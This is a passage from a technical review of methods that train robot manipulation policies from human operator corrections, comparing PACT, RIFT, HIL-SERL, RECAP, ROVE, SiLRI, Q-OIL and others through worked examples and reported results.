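where t_a and t_r are the first and last steps of the segment. Suppose that PACT correctly marks steps 40 to 54 in the plug episode and that the critic prefers the policy's action by 0.2. The target at step 54 then falls by the full 0.2, the target at step 47 by about 0.04, and the target at step 40 by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues apply the weakest correction to the earliest steps because those may have been harmless exploration. In the plug episode, however, the early steps are where the trouble started.

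A second part of PACT pushes the policy towards the operator's first action after the takeover and away from the policy's own proposal. That first action is a questionable example to learn from, because operators often hesitate when they begin a correction.

The team compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Operator's share of steps, HIL-SERL | Operator's share of steps, PACT |
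|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster lever | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick out a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Move an eggplant to a plate | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Average training time also fell, from 81 minutes to 63. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the push on the policy and 60% without the correction to the critic. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the correction to the critic, which reassigns blame.

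The evidence that PACT finds the right steps is more indirect. In the marked segments, the arm moved in a direction about 64 to 83 degrees away from the nearest demonstration, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. That suggests the segments contain poor movements, but it does not show that they begin where the error did. The critic's scores also went from slightly too high to too low, and on four of the five tasks PACT's scores were further than HIL-SERL's from the rewards that followed. This may be appropriate, because those rewards partly reflect the operator's rescue rather than the policy's own actions.

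Liu and colleagues warn that tasks with repeated movements or temporary setbacks can mislead the progress model. For example, a robot that has to pull back a jammed plug before trying again might appear to be making a mistake.

### A robot can avoid takeovers without doing the task

PACT still uses a task reward. A robot that learns only from takeovers may find ways to avoid them that have nothing to do with the task.

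*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates how RLIF can fail, using a simulated spacecraft that has to land. A supervisor stops the craft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learns to stay away from the ground, which fully meets its objective of avoiding stops, but the craft never lands.

Their explanation uses the frequency d(s, a) with which a policy gets into situation s and takes action a there, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the operator steps in at that point, the policy's takeover rate is

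I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

with the sum over all situations and actions. If the policy is free to choose actions at random with any probabilities, the frequencies that it can achieve form a solid with flat sides, called a polytope. The takeover rate is a linear function on this solid, so the policies with the lowest rate form one of its faces. A cut gemstone on a table is a good picture of this. The part that touches the table may be a single corner or a broad side.

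If the operator stepped in at every action that differed from the best one, the face would be a single point, and avoiding takeovers would be the same as doing the task perfectly. If the operator only prevents one particular accident, the face is large and contains many useless policies. Pronovost and colleagues measure the informativeness of takeovers by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face:

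max Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) r\*(s, a)

where d and d′ both have the lowest possible takeover rate and r\* is the true task reward. A small value means that takeovers are informative. If the value is at most ε, any policy on the face is within ε of the best one there. They also prove that when the face has more than one point, no rule for choosing among its policies is right for every possible task.

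Suppose the operator in the plug example steps in only when the plug scrapes against the plate. One policy inserts the plug cleanly, and another holds it in the air until time runs out. Neither causes a takeover, so RLIF gives them the same reward, even though only the first does the task.

The objection also applies to EIL, at least when it learns from a stop button alone. EIL trains the robot to behave well enough that the operator leaves it alone, so hovering counts as success if the operator tolerates it. The theory behind RLIF avoids this problem by assuming that the operator objects to any action that is worse by more than δ, in any situation. That is a strong assumption, since people may watch closely near a fragile object and relax elsewhere. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when a robot stalls, so a real operator might well stop a hovering arm. Real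 takeovers may therefore be more informative than the stops in the lander test.

### Staying close to a policy that already knows something

Pronovost and colleagues propose a repair called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It starts with a prior policy π₀, for example one cloned from demonstrations, and trains a new policy π to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ) ]

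The first term penalises takeovers. The second penalises the policy for behaving differently from the prior, and ω sets how strongly. When ω is very small, RIFT picks the policy most like the prior among those that cause the fewest takeovers. In theory, this policy never has a higher takeover rate than the prior. RLIF corresponds to a prior that picks actions at random, which contains no information about the task. In the plug example, a cloned prior carries the plug towards the socket, so RIFT would favour a policy that keeps moving it there over one that hovers.

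On the lander, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 62% with a simulated supervisor that stepped in whenever an action was clearly worse than the best one. The team then imitated slow human reactions by delaying each stop by a fixed number of steps.

| Delay in steps | RLIF's success | RIFT's success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

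RLIF's results varied a lot between runs, so the differences among the short delays mean little, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. A delayed stop penalizes whatever the craft is doing at that moment, which may be harmless. RIFT can still rely on its prior when the penalty falls on the wrong action.

RIFT also coped well with missed errors, succeeding 95% of the time even when the supervisor ignored 99% of the steps that called for a stop. False alarms reduced success more because each one ends the attempt, so nothing that would have come after it is observed. When false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt 90% of normal-length attempts, RIFT succeeded 91% of the time. At 99%, its success rate was 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

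There is some doubt about how much of this would carry over to real robots, because all the tests used simulated supervisors and training ran for 2.5 million steps, which would take nearly 70 hours on a robot that takes ten actions a second. The version of RLIF in the comparison was RIFT with ω set to zero, which lacks the recorded demonstrations that the original RLIF has in its log at the start.

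RIFT also depends on the prior. In one test, the prior had learned only from takeovers, and so contained no other information about the task. That policy landed the craft almost half the time, and RIFT did not noticeably improve it.

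## The view that the task's outcome should judge the corrections

The simulated spacecraft that learned only to avoid takeovers never landed, because nothing in its training rewarded landing. A task reward adds that incentive, and some researchers argue that it can also be used to judge the operator's actions. In their view, if the robot is told whether it succeeded, a bad correction is more training data. The critic will learn that the correction was bad, so the method doesn't have to assume a skilled operator.

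The argument depends on the critic's update, which scores each action as if the policy will choose the next one, even while the operator is steering. The score for an operator's action therefore depends on where it leaves the robot, not on who took it or how well the operator did afterwards.

Suppose that at step 57 of the plug episode the best action would lead to the reward 40 steps later, but the operator nudges the plug the wrong way. The nudge takes one step and undoing it takes another, so the reward comes two steps later. With γ at 0.99, an accurate critic scores the best action at 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, and the nudge at 0.99⁴², or about 0.66. The policy learns to choose the better action, and can end up better than the operator. But the difference is so small that the critic has to be very accurate to detect a brief hesitation. A correction that ruins the attempt is much easier to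 detect.

### Corrections as ordinary experience

HIL-SERL, the method of Luo and colleagues, follows this view almost completely. It stores corrections in both of its logs, so training replays them more often than the policy's own steps, but it does not train the policy to copy them. If the log of demonstrations and corrections held 5,000 steps and the other log held 25,000, training would replay each correction step six times as often as each policy step.

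For each task, the team trained the reward classifier on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else, which took about five minutes to collect. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate.

HIL-SERL has operators step in often at first, then make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, because the critic then overestimates the value of the robot's situation. A likely reason is that the log contains only the operator's actions in the rescued situations, so the critic has no data on the policy's own actions there, and nearby successes raise its estimates of their value.

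With HIL-SERL, robots succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, after one to two and a half hours of training on most of them. Policies trained to copy people averaged 49.7%. Ten of these were HG-DAgger policies given the same number of episodes and corrections, and the other two copied complete demonstrations. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the policies that copied people. Discounting makes later rewards worth less, so training favors policies that drop the operator's slow movements.

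Corrections still mattered a lot, because learning from reward alone is slow. When the team removed them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, success fell to 48% on inserting a memory card and to zero on assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan. Zhao and colleagues argue that mixing corrections into the robot's other data leaves much of this slowness, while purely imitating them can limit the final result, so they vary how closely the policy follows the operator.

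HIL-SERL can also need a lot of human help. When Lin and colleagues ran it on five other real tasks, it averaged 83.67% success. The operator was in control 54% of the time overall and 77% of the time for towel folding.

### A critic that makes an exception for corrections

RECAP, the method behind the π\*0.6 model, applies the idea to a large vision-language-action model. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence give a reward of −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. A critic V learns to use the camera images and the instruction to predict the total future reward, which for successful attempts is minus the number of steps left.

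The critic scores an action by its advantage, which measures whether things went better than expected over the next N steps:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation N steps later) − V(situation now)

RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, or one second on its robots. In the plug episode, one second is ten steps. The values of V below are invented.

| Starting step | What happens | V now | V ten steps later | Advantage |
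|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | The error begins | −25 | −60 | −45 |
| 55 | The operator hesitates | −60 | −58 | −8 |
| 65 | The operator recovers | −58 | −40 | +8 |

During the hesitation, the operator spends ten steps to get two steps closer to success, so the advantage is negative.

RECAP converts the advantages into labels, usually marking about the best 40% of the policy's recent actions as positive. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. At run time the input always contains the positive label, so the model can learn what bad actions look like without learning to produce them.

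However, RECAP gives every correction a positive label, whatever the critic's estimate. In the plug episode, the hesitation would count as good. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if "human experts always provide good corrective actions", but later write that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and help the robot explore, and they leave speed and finer details to the reward. Their override may also prevent useful rescues from being labelled as bad by a critic that has seen few similar situations. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which describes a system for humanoid robots in shops, also labels every correction as positive.

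RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The espresso data included 414 attempts without corrections and 429 with them, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. For folding T-shirts and shorts, RECAP used no corrections because the policy was already nearly as fast as the operators and hard to correct. Two rounds of 300 attempts still raised throughput by 50%. A reward can be enough without corrections when the robot starts out competent, although it was not enough for HIL-SERL's dashboard task.

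### Three stages in a humanoid takeover

*ROVE* does not assume that corrections are good. Its team, from XPENG Robotics and three universities, worked with a humanoid robot whose body and fingers the operator controls through motion capture. When a supervisor sees trouble, they pause the policy. The operator looks through a headset, tries to match the robot's pose, and then takes control. The match is never perfect, and the operator gets little or no touch feedback. Software smooths the switch to operator control, and the team cuts the pause from the recording.

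ROVE divides a corrected episode into the policy's run, adaptation and recovery. Recovery begins when the operator starts making sustained progress and lasts until the task is done.

The reward at each step is

- 0 at the end of a successful episode
- −500 at the end of a failed run without a takeover
- −500 at the end of the adaptation stage
- −1 at every other step

ROVE's rule helps with the Sirius team's objection that constant rescues leave a critic with too few failures to learn from, because the rule counts the policy's run and the adaptation stage as a failure and the recovery as a success. The penalty depends on the takeover rather than on the task's outcome, so ROVE also draws on the view that takeovers are the real signal.

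In the plug episode, the penalty falls on step 64. The table shows the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode, both with the penalty there and with it moved to step 55, when the operator took over. ROVE does not discount later rewards.

| Step | Stage | Total with the penalty at step 64 | Total with the penalty at step 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Policy's run, error begins | −579 | −579 |
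| 57 | Adaptation | −562 | −63 |
| 65 | Recovery begins | −55 | −55 |
| 80 | Recovery | −40 | −40 |
| 100 | Policy finishes | −20 | −20 |

The earlier penalty makes the hesitation at step 57 look almost as good as the recovery, while ROVE's rule makes it look about as bad as the original error. It is safer to place the boundary too late than too early, because the critic would rather miss a few good recovery steps than learn that fumbling leads to success.

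Even the harmless first step of the episode gets −619 under either rule. As with RLIF, it takes more attempts to show that the harmless steps weren't at fault.

### Learning from the better recoveries

Recoveries also differ in quality. A critic that averages them would set a low standard, so ROVE trains its critic with an expectile loss:

weight × (target − V)²

The target is the reward over the next 16 steps plus the critic's own estimate for the situation after them. The weight is τ if the target is above V and 1 − τ if it is below. ROVE uses τ = 0.7, so an underestimate is penalized more than an overestimate of the same size.

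Suppose the log has two recoveries from the same jammed position, a quick one with a total of −40 and a slow one with a total of −100. An ordinary average would give V = −70, but the expectile loss is smallest at V = 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−100) = −58. The slow recovery then falls 42 short of V instead of 30, and the quick one beats it by 18 instead of 30. With three slow recoveries for every quick one, V would be about −74, compared with an average of −85. V is closer to the better recoveries than the average is, but it is never higher than the best total in the log.

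The expectile loss favours good outcomes whether they came from skill or luck. If a plug happened to slip in after a careless push, the critic's estimate would shift towards that outcome. Implicit Q-learning, a related method, reduces this problem by first averaging the outcomes of each action. ROVE's critic scores situations, not actions, because it also learns from videos of people doing the tasks by hand, which contain no robot actions. The team recorded 180 videos per task, half of them failures.

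The rest of the method resembles RECAP. It labels actions positive if their advantage is in the top 30% and negative otherwise, and it applies the same rule to corrections.

### How ROVE performed

The team tested two tasks, wiping handwriting off a whiteboard and putting a slice of bread in a toaster. The starting policies had learned from 225 and 220 demonstrations, respectively, and each of three rounds added between 69 and 104 episodes. Success rose from 9 of 20 trials (45.0%) to 16 of 20 (80.0%) on the whiteboard, and from 17 of 30 (56.7%) to 26 of 30 (86.7%) on the toaster.

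ROVE had higher average success than the three other methods that learned from the robot's experience. One of them used ROVE's critic to discard bad segments and then cloned the rest, so its lower score suggests that bad examples are useful to keep if they have the right label. Another was HG-DAgger. The third was a version of RECAP that labelled all corrections after the adaptation stage as positive, but this comparison is harder to interpret because its critic was also trained differently.

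HG-DAgger did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and its movements were often hesitant. The team's paper reports this for both tasks, but the *ROVE* project page does so for only one. Either way, copying the corrections made a robot worse on at least one task, which is strong evidence against treating them as good examples on this kind of robot.

The evidence for the timing of the penalty is weaker. On the whiteboard task, the default method succeeded in 80% of trials, and a version with the penalty at the takeover succeeded in 50%. But that version also looked 50 steps ahead instead of 16, and this change alone reduced success to 65%. The timing therefore accounts for the remaining 15 points, or three trials out of 20.

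### When copying does as well as a critic

Critics make mistakes too, and two simulation studies found little or no benefit from using one. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,400 successful recoveries by one operator from the failures of a single policy. They trained new versions of the policy on most of these, then restarted each version from 240 failures that it had not trained on. Success was 29.4 percentage points higher after cloning the recoveries than after the same amount of extra training on demonstrations. Adding a critic that also learned from the failed attempts raised success by only another 1.5 points, too little to establish a gain.

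In this setup, a critic had fewer flawed corrections to detect. The operator repeated unsuccessful attempts from the same starting point and could also discard successful ones, which kept the worst corrections out of the training data. The software also chose when each correction began, so the operator did not have to react to a moving robot.

Cloning also lowered success when the robot started the task normally instead of from a failure, to 30 points below its level before the extra training. Mixing in demonstrations reduced the drop to 16.5 points, although this helped much less under a stricter time limit. This is consistent with HG-DAgger's poor results on the humanoid, and it shows that even successful recoveries can damage a policy that trains on nothing else.

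Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SimPT*, replaced the operator with a motion planner that rescued 98.9% of failed attempts. Across seven simulated tasks, HG-DAgger succeeded 82.14% of the time and RECAP 76.50%, compared with 67.29% for the starting policy. They suggest that RECAP's critic overfitted the limited data and its estimates fluctuated from moment to moment, making the labels unreliable.

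They then tried to fix this with cross-fitting, in which a critic scores only recordings it did not train on, and with a low-pass filter that smooths the critic's estimates over time. Together these raised RECAP's success rate to 79.36% in simulation, still below HG-DAgger's. On a real robot that learned to plug in an Ethernet cable, they raised it from 18 successes in 25 test scenarios to 24 (72% to 96%).

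A reasonable explanation is that a critic helps when the operator's mistakes are larger than the critic's. A motion planner makes few mistakes, so copying it works well, while a person controlling a humanoid makes many. These experiments only partly test this explanation because they also used different robots, tasks and critics.

### When the reward is wrong

All these critics depend on the reward. HIL-SERL's classifier checks every step, so an error rate of 1% on images of unfinished work would produce about one false success in a 120-step attempt. A policy can also learn to reach positions that the classifier mistakes for success. Luo and colleagues sometimes collected extra images to fix such errors. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) uses the operator's interventions to adjust the reward during training, which reduced human effort by 28% across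 six tasks.

Human corrections and the reward can also make up for each other's errors. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a method called ICoPro. A labeller reviews short recordings of the policy and may suggest a better action at a chosen point, but does not take control.

ICoPro repeats three phases. It collects new attempts and suggestions, trains the critic on the suggestions, and then trains the critic on the reward and the suggestions together. The suggestions enter through a margin loss:

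max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_L)

Here a_L is the suggested action, and m(a) is zero for that action and a fixed positive number for all others. Suppose the critic scores steering left at 0.6 and the suggested action, steering right, at 0.5, with a margin of 0.05. The loss is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, and it reaches zero only when the suggested action scores at least 0.05 higher than every alternative. The reward update changes the same scores, so it can outweigh a bad suggestion. When there is no suggestion, the margin loss favours the action that a recent copy of the critic scores highest, which keeps training stable and reduces the number of labels needed.

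The team tested ICoPro on driving and video games, using imperfect game-playing programs as simulated labellers. The labellers gave suggestions on at most 1% of steps. The table shows average scores in three of the games with the larger of two label budgets.

| Game | Reward only | Suggestions only | ICoPro, using both | The labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
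| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |

ICoPro still performed well with up to about a quarter of the suggestions replaced by random actions. With half of them random, it clearly outperformed the labeller.

A small test used 500 suggestions from real people in each of two tasks. In the driving task, the reward penalised only crashes. ICoPro learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of drives, compared with 41% for a policy that cloned the suggestions.

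These results support using both signals, but mistakes in these tasks were much easier to correct than a robot arm's. The player or driver had at most 18 actions to choose from, and the labeller could study a recording without steering. The method also relies on the reward and the person being wrong in different situations. Fine insertion may not meet that condition, because the last few millimetres are hard to judge from a camera and hard to steer by hand.

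## The view that the operator deserves more trust in some situations than in others

A robot that copies an operator learns quickly but picks up the operator's mistakes. Learning with a critic can overcome those mistakes but is slow. Some researchers combine the two within a single task, so the robot copies the operator where the operator is reliable and learns from the task reward elsewhere. In the plug episode, the robot might copy how the operator carries the plug through open air and learn the last few millimetres by trial and error.

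Each method needs some way to estimate which corrections are reliable.

### Consistency as a sign of reliability

Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI (state-wise Lagrangian reinforcement learning from suboptimal interventions), first appeared in December 2025. It keeps the policy close to the operator's actions in situations where the operator does nearly the same thing every time, and gives the policy more freedom where those actions vary.

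SiLRI first fits a bell curve to the operator's actions in each situation s, using a neural network that outputs the average action β(s) and the standard deviation σ(s). The network learns from 20 full demonstrations and all later corrections. It updates only after every 50 new operator steps, because otherwise the standard deviation can shrink to almost nothing.

The next step is to limit how far the policy's action π(s) may be from β(s). Zhao and colleagues start from the KL divergence, the measure of difference that RIFT also uses. For two bell curves with the same spread in every direction, it equals

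‖π(s) − β(s)‖² / 2σ(s)² + a term that depends only on the spreads

Capping this quantity therefore caps the squared distance between the two actions at a multiple of σ(s)². The algorithm itself uses a simpler rule:

‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1

The 6 is the number of ways the gripper can move or turn, σ(s) is the average spread over those six, and the 0.1 adds some slack. Each of the six numbers in an action lies between −1 and 1.

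If the operator is consistent, with a spread of 0.02, the tolerance is 6 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.22. If the spread is 0.3, the tolerance is 1.9. These are squared distances, so the policy's action may be 0.47 from the operator's average in the first case and 1.38 in the second. The rule is looser than the theory behind it. If the factor of 6 were applied to σ², without the added 0.1, the tolerances would be 0.0024 and 0.54, and the policy would have almost no freedom to differ from a consistent operator.

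SiLRI enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that puts a price on breaking a constraint. One price for the whole task would be too high in some situations and too low in others, so another network learns a separate multiplier λ(s) for each situation. The policy then trains to minimise

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

The first term rewards actions that the critic scores highly, and the second penalises distance from the operator's average. Imitation gets three quarters of the weight when λ(s) is 3 and none when λ(s) is 0, which leaves only the critic's score.

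The multiplier has its own loss:

−λ(s) [ ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² − 6σ(s) − 0.1 ]

Suppose the spread is 0.02 and the policy's squared distance from the operator is 0.5. The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.22 = 0.28, and training can lower the loss by raising λ(s), which pulls the policy towards the operator. Once the distance is within the tolerance, the bracket is negative and λ(s) falls towards zero. The multiplier network learns 100 times more slowly than the others because the multiplier can otherwise grow so large that training becomes unstable.

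When a robot was learning to open a cabinet, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, so imitation had more than half of the weight early on and about 23% later.

In the plug episode, the operator's hesitation at step 57 would probably vary between attempts, while the purposeful movement at step 80 would not. SiLRI would then keep the policy close to the operator's actions at step 80 and rely mostly on the critic at step 57.

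### How SiLRI performed

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm. The tasks were closing a bin, opening a cabinet, inserting a USB plug, pushing a T-shaped block into place, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, moving a piece of bread, folding a cloth and picking up a spoon. The version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 has nine tasks.

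SiLRI reached 90% success about 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. On the cabinet, SiLRI took about 15 minutes and HIL-SERL about 35.

For the first ten minutes, however, HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement learning methods. This surprised Zhao and colleagues, because earlier studies had found the opposite. They think the larger workspace explains the difference. Objects could move by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could turn freely, so a robot learning by trial and error had much more to explore.

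HG-DAgger led at first, but its success rate fell to 40% as more clumsy corrections entered its training data. The knot is floppy and the hook is small, so operators sometimes took a long time to hang it. SiLRI reached a steady 100% success rate after 60 minutes.

After training, the robot attempted each task 15 times without help. In a second set of trials, someone moved the object while the robot was working.

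| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | HG-DAgger, object moved | HIL-SERL, object moved | SiLRI, object moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | 7% | 33% | 93% |
| Push the T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 67% | 27% | 20% | 47% |
| Hang the knot | 53% | 0% | 100% | 27% | 0% | 53% |
| Pick up the spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | 27% | 27% | 80% |

The largest gap is on the bin. HG-DAgger closed the bin almost every time when it stayed put and almost never when it moved, which suggests that the policy had learned a narrow set of movements. SiLRI's drop on the knot came mainly from the gripper failing to close. SiLRI used plain behavior cloning to learn when to open and close the gripper, so its critic could not correct this.

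The team also tested the method on the bin task with parts removed. Success fell sharply without the critic. Without imitation, the policy reached a level similar to the full method's, but about 13 minutes later. With a constant multiplier of 0.5, the policy learned as fast as with the full method but got worse later, as more poor corrections came in.

This last comparison comes closest to testing whether trust should depend on the situation, but it is not quite conclusive. SiLRI's multiplier varies between situations, but it also falls during training. A multiplier that was the same in every situation and fell during training might have done as well, and the team did not test one.

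SiLRI still learns more slowly than people do. Zhao and colleagues note that even an unskilled operator can usually hang the knot after a few minutes of practice.

### A bonus that fades

Teegavarapu and colleagues reached a similar compromise in November 2026 without estimating the operator's consistency. They found that real corrections were often poor, so their algorithm, Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for every step the operator controls. The bonus makes the policy more likely to try what the operator did, and the task reward then shows whether that was a good idea.

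A single critic trained this way would go badly wrong, because it would pass the bonus back to earlier steps. The plug episode has 35 operator steps. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a critic that summed the discounted rewards after each action would credit the policy's action at step 54, which provoked the takeover, with

0.1 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99³⁵) ≈ 2.9

from bonuses alone. A policy that inserts the plug without help can never earn more than 1, the reward for success. The critic would therefore prefer scraping the plug against the plate so that the operator comes to the rescue. Even Q-OIL's usual bonus of 0.025 would add 0.73 to the score of the action at step 54. Peng and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they tried giving a plain reward for operator steps.

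Q-OIL avoids this with two critics:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b·g + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The gate g is 1 only while the operator has control. Only the second, optimistic critic includes the bonus, and it takes its estimate of future reward from the first critic, so each bonus counts once, at the step where it is given. In the plug episode, the operator's first action at step 55 scores 0.1 + 0.52 = 0.62, and the policy's action at step 54 scores 0.52. The policy is trained to choose actions that Q_opt scores highly, with a small extra term that trains it to imitate the corrections.

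The 0.52 at step 54 still comes from an attempt that succeeded because the operator rescued it, so the two critics do not solve the problem that Liu and colleagues address with PACT.

Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the leak in a simple simulation where a program had to cross a 20 × 20 grid with help from an unreliable guide. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the program had visited, and the learned policy got stuck. With two critics, the scores rose steadily towards the goal.

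The bonus is the same for every operator step, so the fumble at step 57 gets as much as the recovery at step 80. An accurate critic would score the best action at step 57 only about 0.01 higher than the operator's wrong nudge, and even the usual bonus is larger than that gap. Q-OIL therefore depends on the bonus becoming less important over time. This happens because training draws steps evenly from the whole log, and the operator's share of the log falls as takeovers become rarer. If an operator controlled 5,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 40,000, the share would fall from 50% to 10%. It would not reach zero, and the cloning term keeps the same weight throughout, so a little of the operator's influence should remain.

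### How Q-OIL performed

With a simulated operator modelled on real participants, Q-OIL reached higher success rates than six other methods on three simulated tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues also varied the simulated operator's skill. When the operator always succeeded, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators, who succeeded on about half of their own attempts.

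Four people then supervised six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for 48 training runs. Q-OIL performed best, and HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On a real robot arm, the tasks were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates there were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with nearly 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the real-robot runs, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

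The results for two-armed robots may be the most informative, because the comparison method was the same algorithm with the bonus set to zero. Both versions started from a vision-language-action model and trained a small network to adjust the model's movements.

| Task | Measure | No bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Full success, 30 trials | 0% | 50% |
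| | Operator's share of steps | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a tube into a beaker | Full success, 10 trials | 30% | 70% |
| | Operator's share of steps | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both versions learned to pick up the bottle or hand over the tube. The bonus mattered in the harder second half of each task, as one would expect if it helped the robot explore. On the beans, the two versions differed by four trials out of ten, which is weak evidence by itself.

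Q-OIL's success on the simulated tasks was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, success fell as the bonus grew.

### Comparing the operator with the current policy

The spread of an operator's actions shows how repeatable they are, but it does not show whether they are good. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use the critic to check. Their method, published in May, treats each correction as a reference for the policy's updates. For each corrected step, it stores the operator's action a_h and the policy's overruled proposal a_n, and adds this term to the policy's training loss:

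w(s) × ( ‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_n‖ )

Here a is the action that the policy would take now. The term pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the one that the operator rejected. The learned weight w(s) sets how strongly. In situations with a correction, training pushes w(s) towards

logistic( Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a) )

The weight rises above one half if the critic scores the operator's action higher than the policy's current one, and falls below one half once the policy's action scores higher. In situations that the policy handled without help, training moves the weight towards zero.

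The weight changes little with the critic's scores. With a reward of 1 for success, the two scores should differ by at most about 1, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73. Suppose the critic scores the operator's action 0.2 higher than the policy's at step 80 of the plug episode and scores the two equally at step 57. The targets are then 0.55 and 0.50, so the hesitation would still influence the policy nearly as much as the recovery.

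Mo and colleagues tested the method on three real tasks. The table shows success without human help after training. They used a version of PVP that they had adapted to sparse rewards.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | PVP, adapted | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 32% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 34% | 66% | 68% |

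SiLRI and OHP-RL were close on two of the three tasks, and both did much better than the other methods on the sandbag, which changes shape as the robot moves it. These results are stronger evidence for varying trust in the operator by situation than for either method's way of measuring reliability.

When the team fixed the weight at 0.5 on the bell, success fell from 100% to 76%. Another version replaced the critic's comparison with a constant target of 0.5 but still pushed the weight towards zero where the policy had needed no help. It succeeded every time, but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the operator's influence to situations where the policy needed help. Without the task reward, success was 34%.

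### What a wide spread might mean

SiLRI's rule treats inconsistent actions as less reliable, but an operator's actions may also vary because there are several good ways to do something. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that a robot can pick up by the handle or the rim.

Suppose that in the plug episode the operator steers around an obstacle by moving left (−0.5) in half of the corrections and right (+0.5) in the other half. The sideways movement then has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5. If the spread in each of the other five directions is only 0.02, the average spread over all six is 0.1, and SiLRI's tolerance is 6 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. Moving left and moving right each have a squared distance of 0.25 from the average, which is within the tolerance, so the policy can choose either.

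Loosening the limit is therefore sensible whether the operator is clumsy or merely flexible, because the average is a poor guide in both cases. But the method loses the information that both routes work, so the critic has to relearn at least one of them. Early in training, the high multiplier also pulls the policy towards the average, which here leads straight into the obstacle. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) raises the related objection that when a method always imitates logged actions, a mixed log keeps pulling the policy between different kinds of example.

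Teegavarapu and colleagues found that trained policies often favored different actions from those operators had used in corrections, though both usually succeeded. For example, one might grasp an object from the left and the other from the right.

Some evidence also suggests that SiLRI's assumption can be backwards. Zhao and colleagues observed that operators were least consistent where the task demanded precision. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, observed the opposite: people have "multiple casual yet reasonable choices" in the easy parts of a task and act more alike in the precise parts. Their method speeds up recorded demonstrations, most of all in the parts where actions vary. Across 11 simulated tasks, policies of one type that trained on the faster recordings were 2.1 times as fast, and average success rose from 77% to 82%. If the parts with varied actions had been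 the difficult ones, speeding them up the most should have lowered success.

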